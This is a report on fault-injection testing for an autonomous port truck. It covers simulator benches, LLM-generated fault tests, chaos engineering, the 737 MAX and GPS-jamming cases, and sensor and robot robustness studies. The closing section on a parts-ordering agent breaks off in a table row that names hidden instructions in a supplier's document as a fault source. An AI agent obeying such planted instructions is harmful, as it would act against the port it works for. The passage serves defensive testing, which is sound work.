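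### The hardware-in-the-loop bench

A simulation on a fast office computer can hide timing problems that occur on the truck's own computer. A bench can reveal them because that computer is part of the loop:

1. The simulator calculates where the truck, the trailer and the workers are, and what the cameras and lidar would measure.
2. A signal interface converts these measurements into the form in which the real sensors would send them, such as packets on a network cable. The tester injects the lag here by holding back the lidar packets.
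3. The truck's computer receives the signals, runs the vendor's driving software and sends out steering, throttle and brake commands.
4. The interface returns these commands to the simulator, which moves the truck accordingly and calculates the next measurements.

The loop has to run in real time, because the truck's computer can't wait for the simulator. If a scan is due every 100 milliseconds but the simulator needs 130 to calculate it, the bench adds a delay that grows with each scan. Before injecting any faults, the tester should therefore measure the delay of the whole loop and check that the truck drives normally on the bench. The clocks of the simulator and the truck's computer also have to agree, or every time stamp will be slightly wrong.

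*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used such a bench at the University of California, Irvine. The simulator ran on a workstation connected by Ethernet to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer common in robots. The Jetson received images from three or six simulated cameras ten times a second and sent back control commands a hundred times a second. The hardware cost less than $5,000, while a test car costs more than $50,000, not counting insurance, maintenance and safety staff. A bench for a commercial truck would probably cost much more, because it has to reproduce the truck's own connectors and message formats.

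The researchers injected two kinds of sensor fault: they delayed camera images, and they shifted or rotated the recorded positions of the cameras as if someone had knocked a mounting. They counted an image as lost if it arrived later than the software would tolerate. A port should ask the vendor what this limit is. If the truck's software rejects lidar scans older than 150 milliseconds, a delay of 200 milliseconds leaves it with no usable lidar data. If the limit is 250 milliseconds, the truck keeps driving on old data.

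They also injected faults by flipping individual bits in the computer's main processor and graphics processor. Faults in the software that controls steering and braking did the most harm, since its output passes through little else before reaching the wheels. Faults in the software that recognises objects did the least.

### Generating tests with a language model

Setting up each kind of fault on the bench by hand took an estimated 12 hours. FaultGene, a language model, automates this work. It takes a traffic situation and a description of a fault, and writes a program that runs the situation with that fault.

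Yuan and Kurdahi trained the model on 600 combinations of situation and fault, and tested it on 200 others. For a driving system with separate parts for perception, planning and control, 96% of the generated programs compiled and 93% of those ran to the end, so about 89% were usable. Without the training, about 55% were usable.

The generated tests also gave results close to those of the handmade bench tests. The table shows how often this driving system completed its task when the cameras lost some of their images:

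| Images lost | Following a car: handmade | Following a car: generated | Overtaking: handmade | Overtaking: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 73.8% | 71.7% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

Losing one image in ten made the system fail almost half the time when it was overtaking, but had little effect when it was following another vehicle. A port that tested its trucks only while they followed other vehicles would therefore underestimate the fault.

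The generated tests ranked the situations correctly, but at the highest loss rate they made overtaking look safer than the handmade tests did. The agreement is less surprising given that the researchers used handmade tests to correct FaultGene's training examples. They kept a corrected example only if the fault visibly worsened the driving, so the share of failed runs in a generated set is not an estimate of how often the truck would fail in service.

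For 20 types of fault and 1,000 runs, the estimated preparation time falls from 240 hours to about 3. The runs still take 200 hours, so the total falls by about half, from 440 hours to about 203. These figures exclude the work of preparing the training examples. At 12 minutes per run, including setup, the 480 runs that cover every triple in the port's list would take 96 hours, or four days if the bench also runs at night.

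FaultGene doesn't yet account for timing when it generates tests, and its bench had cameras but no lidar. Testers would therefore still have to write a test for delayed lidar data by hand.

### The closed track

On a closed track, the port can test the complete truck with its real lidar, brakes and tyres. To create the lag, a tester can connect a small computer partway along the lidar's cable to hold each packet for 200 milliseconds before passing it on. If the truck's computer accepts only packets with a valid digital signature, the device can still delay them but can't change their time stamps, so the vendor would have to help with the version of the test that uses wrong time stamps.

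The trailer should be foam and the worker should be a dummy, but a loaded truck with a deliberately impaired sensor can still leave the test area or hit someone on the test team. The team needs an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the lidar or the truck's driving software, and should start testing at walking pace. Each run takes several minutes, and no two are identical, because the sun moves, the brakes warm up and the team puts the trailer back 20 centimetres from where it was.

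Track tests show what the simulator got wrong. The simulation of the miniature vehicle used a constant delay, but the delay over the real vehicle's radio link varied widely. In one measurement, 5% of the delays were longer than 119 milliseconds, about twice the median. In three sessions a few minutes apart, that threshold was near 80 milliseconds. A control program that copes with a steady delay of 60 milliseconds may still oversteer when a very late image arrives after a series of prompt ones.

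A port can reduce this gap by recording delays on the real truck and replaying them in the simulator. It can also repeat a dozen simulated runs on the track and compare how far from the trailer the truck stops. If the truck stops 3 metres away in the simulator but 1 metre away on the track, the port shouldn't rely on any simulated run that passed the test by a margin of less than 2 metres. A dozen runs won't show how accurately the simulator models faults that nobody tried on the track.

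### Live operation and chaos engineering

A working terminal contains things that nobody thought to simulate, such as a lorry driver who gets out to check his tyres. Chaos engineers accept the risk of injecting faults into live systems for similar reasons. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of their method last updated in 2019, strongly prefers experiments on real traffic because systems' behaviour varies with patterns of use.

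*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix injects faults into its live system. The company's bookmarks service records where each viewer stopped watching. The engineers want to know whether people can still watch films when that service fails.

They first choose a measure of normal service, the number of videos that start successfully per second. Then they predict that without bookmarks, viewers will lose their place but start as many videos as before. The platform picks 1% of users at random and makes all their requests to the bookmarks service fail. Another random 1%, the comparison group, gets normal service through an identical set of servers. If the groups differ in how many videos they start, the prediction was wrong.

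Several rules limit the damage. All experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. They run only on weekdays between nine and five, when engineers are at work to fix problems. The platform stops an experiment automatically if too many viewers have trouble. Netflix's usual measurements are about five minutes old, so the engineers built a count of successful and failed starts that lags by only seconds. An earlier example, in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017), exposed 0.15% of requests to the fault for 30 minutes.

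The experiments found several waiting times that engineers had set wrongly, but they can also miss problems. If a fault affects only one rare brand of television, the total number of video starts hardly changes. The injection tool could also produce only one type of error at each point. Netflix's systems coped well when one service returned errors, but the tool couldn't imitate an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them.

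The port can apply much of this. It can write down a prediction before the run, such as "the truck will slow to 8 km/h and deliver its container no more than a minute late". It can compare the affected truck with others doing the same work in the same hour, and run the test only when the vendor's engineers are on site.

Limiting exposure works less well, because one per cent of 30 trucks is less than one truck, and a single truck can kill someone. If a film won't start on Netflix, the viewer can try again and the company can undo the fault by changing a setting, but a port can't undo a collision. The port's stop rule would also have to act much faster than Netflix's, because a truck at 15 km/h travels about 21 metres in five seconds. An independent scanner on the truck could apply the brakes whenever anything comes too close, but the port should count each intervention as a failure of the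 driving software.

The vendor and the port have agreed to a live trial, but a lorry driver checking his tyres at the port hasn't. Delaying the lidar data on a loaded truck near him would be hard to justify when the port could learn most of the same things on a track.

A safer alternative is a shadow test. A second copy of the driving software receives the late lidar data while the normal copy drives the truck, and the port compares their commands. If the second copy would have braked much later, the port has found a problem without endangering anyone. But the second copy's commands never affect the truck, so the test doesn't show whether it would have recovered. Shadow tests suit software agents better, since a copy that receives false stock figures can place its orders in a dummy system.

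### Injecting the cause or only its effect: the Boeing 737 MAX

A tester can often create a fault's expected effect directly instead of injecting the fault itself. This is simpler and covers every possible cause of that effect at once, but it leaves out any other effects the real cause would have had.

Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX are the best-known example. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the left sensor gave false high readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

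The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed this danger. Boeing tested pilots in a flight simulator by moving the simulated stabiliser as fast and as far as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier forces on the control column and noticed the nose going down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test the pilots' response regardless of the underlying cause, so it didn't simulate a false sensor reading.

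On the real flights, the false reading also set off other alarms. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall, and the IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE alerts showed that the two airspeed readings differed and the two altitude readings differed. All three alarms were missing from the simulator tests. The airline crews therefore had to work out which of several warnings to act on first, as well as deal with the moving stabiliser that Boeing's pilots had faced.

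HeraldNet reports that Boeing's tests also didn't simulate MCAS acting many times in a row, and that the test pilots recovered by simply pulling back on the column. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in about six minutes.

The omission affected the design as well as the test. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, it classified unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions didn't adequately account for how multiple alerts would affect pilots. It didn't claim that a better simulator test would have prevented the crashes, and a different crew had safely landed the same Lion Air aircraft with the same sensor fault the day before it crashed. But a test with a false sensor reading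 would at least have shown the pilots the full set of alarms.

The port could make the same mistake with its late lidar. If the real cause is an overloaded network inside the truck, the overload may also delay the cameras, the brake commands and the alarm to the control room. A device that delays only the lidar packets leaves these on time, so the truck passes. The device is precise and its tests are easy to repeat, so the port can still use it for most runs, but the port should also overload the network a few times and check whether the truck behaves the same way.

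Yuan and Kurdahi describe FaultGene's generated tests as capturing the effects of faults injected on the bench. A buyer should find out whether a particular test still flips bits in the real processor or only reproduces the effects of earlier bit flips.

### The air ambulance crash in New Mexico

Some faults affect more than the product being tested. Covering a lens affects one truck, but a satellite-navigation jammer affects every receiver within range.

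Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance on its way to collect a patient crashed in the Capitan Mountains of New Mexico, killing the two pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area during the flight. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

- At 00:00, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that the aircraft had lost GPS and asked for a heading.
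- At 00:01, the controller asked a supervisor to have the military stop jamming. The supervisor contacted the military at about 00:05, and the aircraft's position reports returned to their normal frequency at 00:07.
- At 00:08, the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and the controller cleared them to approach visually. It was a dark, moonless night, and the mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport.
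- At about 00:10, the supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming. The position reports became sparse again.
- At about 00:15, the aircraft hit the mountain at an elevation of about 9,950 feet.

Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one of them needed extra help to find a navigation beacon on the ground.

The NTSB has not declared a probable cause. Vincent (2026), in *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians*, reported in November that the investigation was still open, and the final report is due in 2027. The timing makes it reasonable to ask if jamming contributed, but the crew had already said they could see their destination. *ABC News' Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* quotes a retired airline pilot who says losing GPS should not by itself cause a crash, so something else must have happened too.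 The University of Texas Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) calls jamming a factor in the NTSB's report, which goes further than the report does.

The military had warned pilots about the jamming in a notice included in the crew's briefing. The notice covered a radius of 210 nautical miles (about 390 km) at 50 feet above the ground and 366 nautical miles (about 680 km) at high altitude. The *Department of the Interior's GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin issued after the crash, notes that such tests are routine. But Vincent cites Lisa Dyer, head of a GPS industry group, who says that a federal safety database contains cases in which pilots received no notice. Dyer wants the military to find a larger test range.

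Safety measures can also have side effects. Todd Humphreys of the Texas laboratory, who has taken part in tests at the Army's White Sands Missile Range, says that some tests there use false GPS signals. The Army placed powerful jammers along the edge of the range to drown out these signals so that they would not mislead civilian aircraft. The jammers also deprive aircraft of GPS, though a pilot with no GPS position is probably safer than one with a false position.

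Whatever caused the crash, the jamming was slow to stop. More than six minutes passed between the controller's request and the return of normal position reports. At 150 knots, its last recorded speed, the aircraft would cover about 28 km in six minutes. The jamming also resumed before the aircraft had landed. Anyone who jams signals near other people's aircraft or vehicles needs a direct line to the jammer's operator, and a rule that the jammer stays off until everyone who reported trouble has landed or stopped.

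### Permission to jam

These dangers are one reason realistic jamming requires permission. In the United States, a test that interferes with GPS or communications must satisfy the rules of the Pentagon, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*). According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the restrictions affect government and commercial ranges and can cover frequency-hopping radios as well as jammers. Officials of the drone programme behind the Gauntlets said in 2026 that arranging each test was slow. They were working on simpler permissions but expected no quick solution.

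Small companies suffer most because few of them have access to a range. Albon describes a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025 to which five companies brought drones and radios. Most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. The systems had trouble at first following routes and keeping track of targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology was immature. A buyer who sees a drone fail in such a trial can't tell whether jamming or immature technology was responsible unless the drone also flies the same route without jamming.

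A port can't switch on a jammer either, since this is illegal for private companies in most countries and nearby ships depend on the same satellites. It could unplug the truck's antenna, but this reproduces only the complete loss of position, and a jammed receiver may first report a position that jumps or drifts. A laboratory can reproduce this behaviour by connecting the receiver to a signal generator by cable, or by placing the truck in a shielded room and transmitting the interference there. However, the cable bypasses the antenna, and few shielded rooms are large enough for a truck to drive in. The port could therefore record the receiver's behaviour in the laboratory and replay it to the truck's computer on the track, without transmitting any interference.

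## What tests with degraded sensors have found

The port needs a recording of a jammed receiver's behaviour to replay it on the track. Nobody has recordings of most other faults, so testers describe the damage with a few numbers and a program applies it. In experiments, a small change in one of these numbers has often determined whether a fault was harmless or caused a collision.

### Fault models, sensor by sensor

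A camera image is a grid of pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Additive noise changes every pixel a little:

*x*′ = *x* + *σz*

Here *x* is the pixel's original brightness, *z* is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. The program draws a new *z* for each pixel, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. With *σ* = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 ends up between 0.4 and 0.6 about two times in three. The noisy image looks like a photograph taken in poor light.

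To cover part of the lens, the program uses a mask:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mc*

The mask value *m* is 1 where the cover hides the pixel and 0 where the view is clear, and *c* is the brightness of the cover. The average of *m* over the image is the share occluded. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a patch of 480 by 540 pixels covers 12.5%. The position of the patch also matters, because it may hide a piece of sky or the trailer. Real dirt sits too close to the lens to be in focus, so it appears as a soft smear, which a tester can imitate with values of *m* between 0 and 1.

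Images can also go missing. If a program drops each image independently with a probability of 10%, the probability that it drops three given consecutive images is one in a thousand. But a loose connector may lose ten in a row. At ten images a second and 15 km/h, the truck then travels about 4 metres without a new image. The port should therefore specify the longest gap as well as the share of lost images.

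The other sensors have their own typical faults:

| Sensor | Fault | What the tester sets | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Missing points | Share of points, direction, distance | Rain, dirt on the sensor's window |
| Lidar | Misalignment | Angle and offset | A knocked mounting |
| Radar | False object | Position, speed, duration | A reflection from a container wall |
| Radar | Missing object | Which object, for how long | Interference from another radar |
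| Satellite receiver | False position | Offset, rate of drift, duration | Reflections from a crane, false signals |
| Any | Delay | Milliseconds, and whether the time stamp is right | An overloaded network |

Rotating a lidar by 1 degree shifts the measured position of an object 30 metres away by about half a metre, and a 5-degree rotation shifts it by 2.6 metres. A satellite positioning error that grows by 10 centimetres a second reaches 3 metres after half a minute, although no single reading jumps.

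*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration of such faults in a complete driving system. A neural network drove a simulated car through a town using one front camera, while the tool damaged its images or delayed its commands. Traffic violations per kilometre rose significantly as the delay grew to 30 images, or two seconds. These were preliminary results from a single driving program. Later studies have compared faults that look alike, found settings that do no harm, and measured how the machine affects its surroundings as well as whether it finishes its task.

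### False perceptions at a junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) injected the effects of faults rather than their causes, by changing the list of objects that a car's control software receives. They call the false entries and omissions hallucinations.

In the simulation, a car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five other cars, which have the right of way, approach from the left at up to 54 km/h, and the control software looks for a gap between them. Of the study's 18,356 runs, 8,695 have no injected hallucinations. The other 9,661 cover 200 combinations of hallucination type, setting, probability and persistence.

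| Hallucination | Settings | Odds of a collision, compared with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | The first, second or third crossing car disappears | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | A strip 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Rotated positions | 5 to 25 degrees to the left or right | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | A car that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| Delay | About 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 times |
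| Wrong distance | An error of up to 100% | 1.5 times, possibly by chance |

Across all fault types, injection roughly tripled the odds of a collision (the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one). The study's figures imply that collisions rose from a little over 1% of runs to about 4%.

Some settings did no measurable harm. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but none of the rotations to the left changed the odds significantly. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, while 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding or inventing the first car multiplied the odds by about 6, but doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of the junction and the timing of the traffic. A port that rotated a sensor in only one direction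 could easily miss the increase in collisions.

The 0.29-second delay that was harmless in simulation is longer than the 0.2-second lidar lag in the port's test, but that doesn't show that the port's truck is safe. The simulated car was choosing a gap in traffic it could see from far away, while a truck that comes upon a worker behind a container has less time to react.

The table also understates how dangerous some faults are once they occur. For half of the combinations, the program decided at random at the start of each run whether to include a permanent fault, with a chance of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The average chance was about 18%, so most of these runs had no fault. The odds of a collision in this group were still 3.9 times the baseline. If the fault-free runs went as well as the baseline runs, about one in five runs with a permanent fault must have ended in a collision.

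The same arithmetic casts doubt on the study's other measure, the smallest distance between the car and the crossing traffic. It averaged 8.6 metres in the baseline runs and 1.7 metres less in the group with permanent faults. If only 18% of those runs had a fault, the distance in the faulty runs would have had to shrink by about 9.5 metres on average, more than the entire baseline distance. Something besides the faults probably differed between the two sets of runs. The injection software may have slowed the control loop even when it was injecting nothing, which is the intrusiveness that Benso and colleagues warned about. The collision figures seem more reliable, because at the two lowest probabilities the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline.

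The port can easily avoid this problem by doing its comparison runs with the injection device connected but idle, and by logging every moment a fault was active. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report the number of fault activations.

A run in this study could also end with the vehicle waiting forever at the junction. The reported measures don't include such runs, so a phantom car that only stopped the vehicle would look harmless. The simulation used a simple control program and a single junction, so the six fault types might rank differently in another vehicle.

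### Black and frozen cameras on robot arms

Some robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Most models do well on these tasks, but they do worse when something disturbs their input.

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports that models succeeded in 79% to 97% of normal runs and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. Occlusion did the most harm, reducing success rates to a third of normal on average. Rates fell to 39% of normal with errors in the measured position of the gripper, 48% with delayed movements, and 78% with extra objects on the table. Normal scores also didn't reliably show which model would do best with disturbances. AVA-VLA succeeded slightly more often than CogACT in normal runs, 95% against 94%,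 but less often in disturbed ones, 50% against 58%.

A camera that works perfectly can still cause failures if its viewpoint changes. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), modest changes, such as a different camera viewpoint or a different starting position of the robot arm, cut success from 95% to below 30%. A truck whose camera has been knocked sideways has a similar problem.

Performance can also collapse between two neighbouring levels of severity. One model in *StableVLA* (2026) completed 80% of one group of tasks with clean images and 50.2% with additive noise at severity 3, but only 0.6% at severity 4. Another completed 89.2% at severity 4. A buyer who tests a single level learns little about the next one up, so the port should increase the severity step by step until the truck fails.

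The most detailed comparison of two camera faults comes from Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. They tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T, on an arm with one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. They either turned one camera's image black or froze it at the last picture. The table shows π0.5 with a wrist-camera fault from the start of the task, with 150 runs per column:

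| Share of runs in which the robot | No fault | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| moved another object by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| pressed with more than 100 newtons for a quarter of a second | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

A tester who recorded only completed tasks would see two bad results, but the other rows show that the robot with the black image mostly failed gently, while the one with the frozen image often pushed hard against its surroundings. The robot also moved less than usual with the black image, which probably limited the damage. Unlike a black image, a frozen one gives false information about where things are, because it shows a plausible scene that is out of date.

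During the first second after the images froze, the movement commands were almost identical to those in normal runs. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the freeze began, their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one. A port that froze a camera for only one second might therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the truck can handle frozen images.

The timing of the fault also mattered. When the wrist camera froze after the gripper had closed on the object, π0.5 completed 69.3% of its tasks, compared with none when the camera froze at the start. When the scene camera froze after the gripper had closed, π0.5 completed only 6.7%, presumably because the robot still had to find where the object belonged.

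Suh and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, ten times for each fault. It succeeded in all ten normal runs, in nine with the scene camera black, and in five with it frozen. It never succeeded with a fault in the wrist camera. In two of the nine successful runs with the scene camera black, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. The faults ranked in the same order as in simulation, but the success rates differed. With the scene camera black, success fell to 23% in one set of simulated tasks but only to 90% on the real arm. The robot and the task were also different, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the simulator.

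A vendor can train a model to handle a known fault. When Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera in 20% of π0.5's training examples, the model performed much better with black images and somewhat better with frozen ones. Success with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7% to 53%. But in one version of the model, the training that reduced excessive joint speeds with frozen images also raised unwanted contact from 5.9% to 10% of time steps. A buyer who is told that a product handles camera faults should therefore ask what else the training changed.

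### Why one fault often does nothing

A fault in a product with several sensors can leave the test result unchanged. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) note in *Machine Learning Testing* that errors may grow or shrink as they pass through a system, and that one fault may mask another.

Redundancy is the simplest reason. Suppose the port's truck brakes if either its camera or its lidar detects a trailer, each sensor misses 2% of trailers in good conditions, and the misses are independent. The truck then misses 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of trailers. If mud raises the camera's miss rate to 50%, the truck misses 0.5 × 0.02 = 1%, which a tester would be unlikely to notice in 20 runs. Heavy rain that raises the lidar's miss rate to 50% has the same effect. With both mud and rain, the truck misses 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of trailers, or about five in 20 runs.

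The effects of the faults multiply because each fault removes the protection against the other. Real conditions are likely to be worse than this calculation because the misses aren't independent. For example, a lorry that throws up muddy water may coat both sensors at once.

Suh and colleagues found this pattern in their robots. Some versions of the models received the arm's own measurements of its position and grip, while others had to rely on the cameras. The table shows how often π0.5 dropped an object when the wrist camera went black after it had gripped the object:

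| | Wrist camera working | Wrist camera black |
|---|---|---|
| With position measurements | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Without them | 1.3% | 28.7% |

With the camera working, the measurements made no difference, so they would have seemed unnecessary in a normal demonstration. When the camera image was black, GR00T's drop rate was 6.7% with the measurements and 42.7% without them. The versions without measurements were trained that way from the start, so a robot that suddenly lost them in the middle of a task might do worse. Suh and colleagues also trained each version only once.

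*LIBERO-Occ* (2026) similarly found that removing a robot's second camera did much more harm when an object was already blocking part of the first camera's view.

Filtering over time also hides faults. Driving software usually keeps tracking an object for a moment after the sensors lose it, since real objects don't suddenly vanish. Suppose the truck's software keeps tracking a trailer for up to five images without a detection. Dropping four images in a row then does no harm, and neither does a slightly blurred lens that makes the software miss the trailer in an occasional image. But if the software also misses the trailer in the images just before and after the four dropped ones, it has gone six images without a detection and stops tracking the trailer. The same kind of filtering helps explain why thousands of random single faults did no harm in the DriveFI experiments.

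A filter that makes the software wait for three consecutive detections before it registers an obstacle also makes the truck react later. A filter that copes well with noise may therefore make the truck more sensitive to a delay.

A severe fault can also hide a milder one. If the truck stops whenever a lens is covered, it never drives on with only the lidar, so the port learns nothing about a crookedly mounted lidar by covering the lens. For each pair of faults from its fault tree, the port should therefore do four sets of runs: with no fault, with each fault alone, and with both.

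### Do synthetic faults predict real weather and dirt?

Computer-generated noise, blur and snow are cheap and repeatable. A buyer needs to know whether a product that performs well with them will also perform well in real conditions, such as a wet February night at the quay.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues tested 204 programs that recognise objects in photographs. After adjustment for accuracy on ordinary images, programs that coped better with synthetic damage often did little or no better on natural changes, such as newly collected photographs or neighbouring frames of a video. Training on larger and more varied collections of images sometimes helped.

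In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion. They studied programs trained on ordinary street images to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. They tested each program on 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

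They compared the two sets of scores with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

On average, programs that did well on synthetic damage also did well in real bad weather. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers can largely do without collecting real images for such comparisons. But their results for single conditions show that a synthetic corruption doesn't always predict performance well in the real condition it is named after. Synthetic fog was a poor guide to real fog, and synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, was a better one. The weak result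 for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes an image lighter.

The two studies partly measured different things. Taori and colleagues looked for robustness beyond what a program's ordinary accuracy would predict. Agnihotri and colleagues compared total scores, and a program that is better at everything will score well on both kinds of damage. A strong correlation is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that training against synthetic noise gives little protection against other kinds of damage. The natural changes also differed, since new photographs of household objects have little in common with snow on a road.

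The earlier study recommends testing on natural changes, while the newer one treats synthetic damage as a reliable substitute. For a buyer, the earlier advice is safer. A correlation between synthetic and real results can help rank ten products, but it can't show how far one product's performance will fall. If every program lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation would still be perfect. Neither study includes dirt on the lens, and the four real conditions in the newer one don't include glare.

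A vendor's improvement on one kind of synthetic damage may not carry over to other kinds. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested a defence that finds and replaces the parts of an image that confuse a robot. The defence raised performance by 22.3% with dead pixels and 7.3% with additive noise, but by only 4.0% on average across all types of visual damage.

More recently, researchers have tried to make the synthetic damage more realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test for programs that count people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow until they match real photographs on selected measures of appearance. Each severity level must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather, so a tester can't use snow far denser than any in the photographs. *CrowdCC* doesn't test whether the programs that do best in artificial rain also do best in real rain, as the paper acknowledges.

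*CrowdCC* also compares its corruptions with each other. Among 253 pairs, only lens flare and haze had a correlation above 0.9 in how they affected the different programs. Most corruptions therefore add information that the others don't, and a port that can run only a few should choose dissimilar ones.

The port can check whether synthetic mud affects its own truck's software as real mud does. It could record one drive past the trailer with a clean lens and another with real mud on the lens, then add synthetic mud to the clean recording and compare how far away the software first detects the trailer in the two muddy recordings. If the distances are 24 metres with synthetic mud and 11 with real mud, the synthetic version is too mild. The port should repeat this for a few kinds of dirt, because a match for wet mud is weak evidence of a match for dried salt.

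### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Evidence from public roads comes from an ongoing investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. It uses only cameras to perceive the road, because Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Tesla then added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

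NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had counted nine such crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

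On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and said it would examine six more recent incidents. Tesla had begun developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the updated software also fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers properly.

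These findings come from an investigation that was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA was requesting evidence and had not concluded that the cars had a defect. A failure rate can't be calculated from nine crashes among millions of vehicles, because NHTSA didn't know how far the cars had driven in fog or glare with the system on. There may also have been more crashes, since Tesla described gaps in its data that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

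The investigation supports the laboratory finding that software may not detect when a camera is delivering a steady stream of images that are useless for the task. Testers usually switch a fault on suddenly, and a completely black image is easy to recognise. But glare and dust can build up gradually and leave parts of the image intact, so a product that reliably detects tape over its lens may still miss them.

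Some perception errors are less serious. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that on 2 July 2026 NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into 695,000 Teslas that had slowed down unexpectedly, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This fits the results from the simulated junction, where missed vehicles caused more collisions than phantom ones, but two inquiries are too few to establish a pattern.

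NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla the same day, asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and how long after the warning it switches off. It also asks how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The letter excludes conditions that the vehicle can clear itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on.

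A port could record the same intervals for its trucks, with the control room in the driver's place. The tester could spray the lens with salt water every few seconds, instead of covering it all at once, while the truck drives towards the foam trailer. If the truck stops detecting the trailer when it is 20 metres away but raises its alarm only six seconds later, the alarm comes too late, because at 15 km/h the truck travels 25 metres in that time.

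## What tests with corrupted context and failing tools have found

Besides trucks, the port might buy a software agent that orders their spare parts. The agent relies on replies from other programs, such as a count of the brake discs in stock or confirmation that an order went through. A false stock figure looks normal, as a frozen camera image does.

### The agent's loop and where faults enter

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called the harness. The harness repeats the steps below until the model outputs a final answer instead of another tool call.

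| Step | Example | Faults that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Read the context | The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a price list | An outdated price list, or hidden instructions in a supplier's document |
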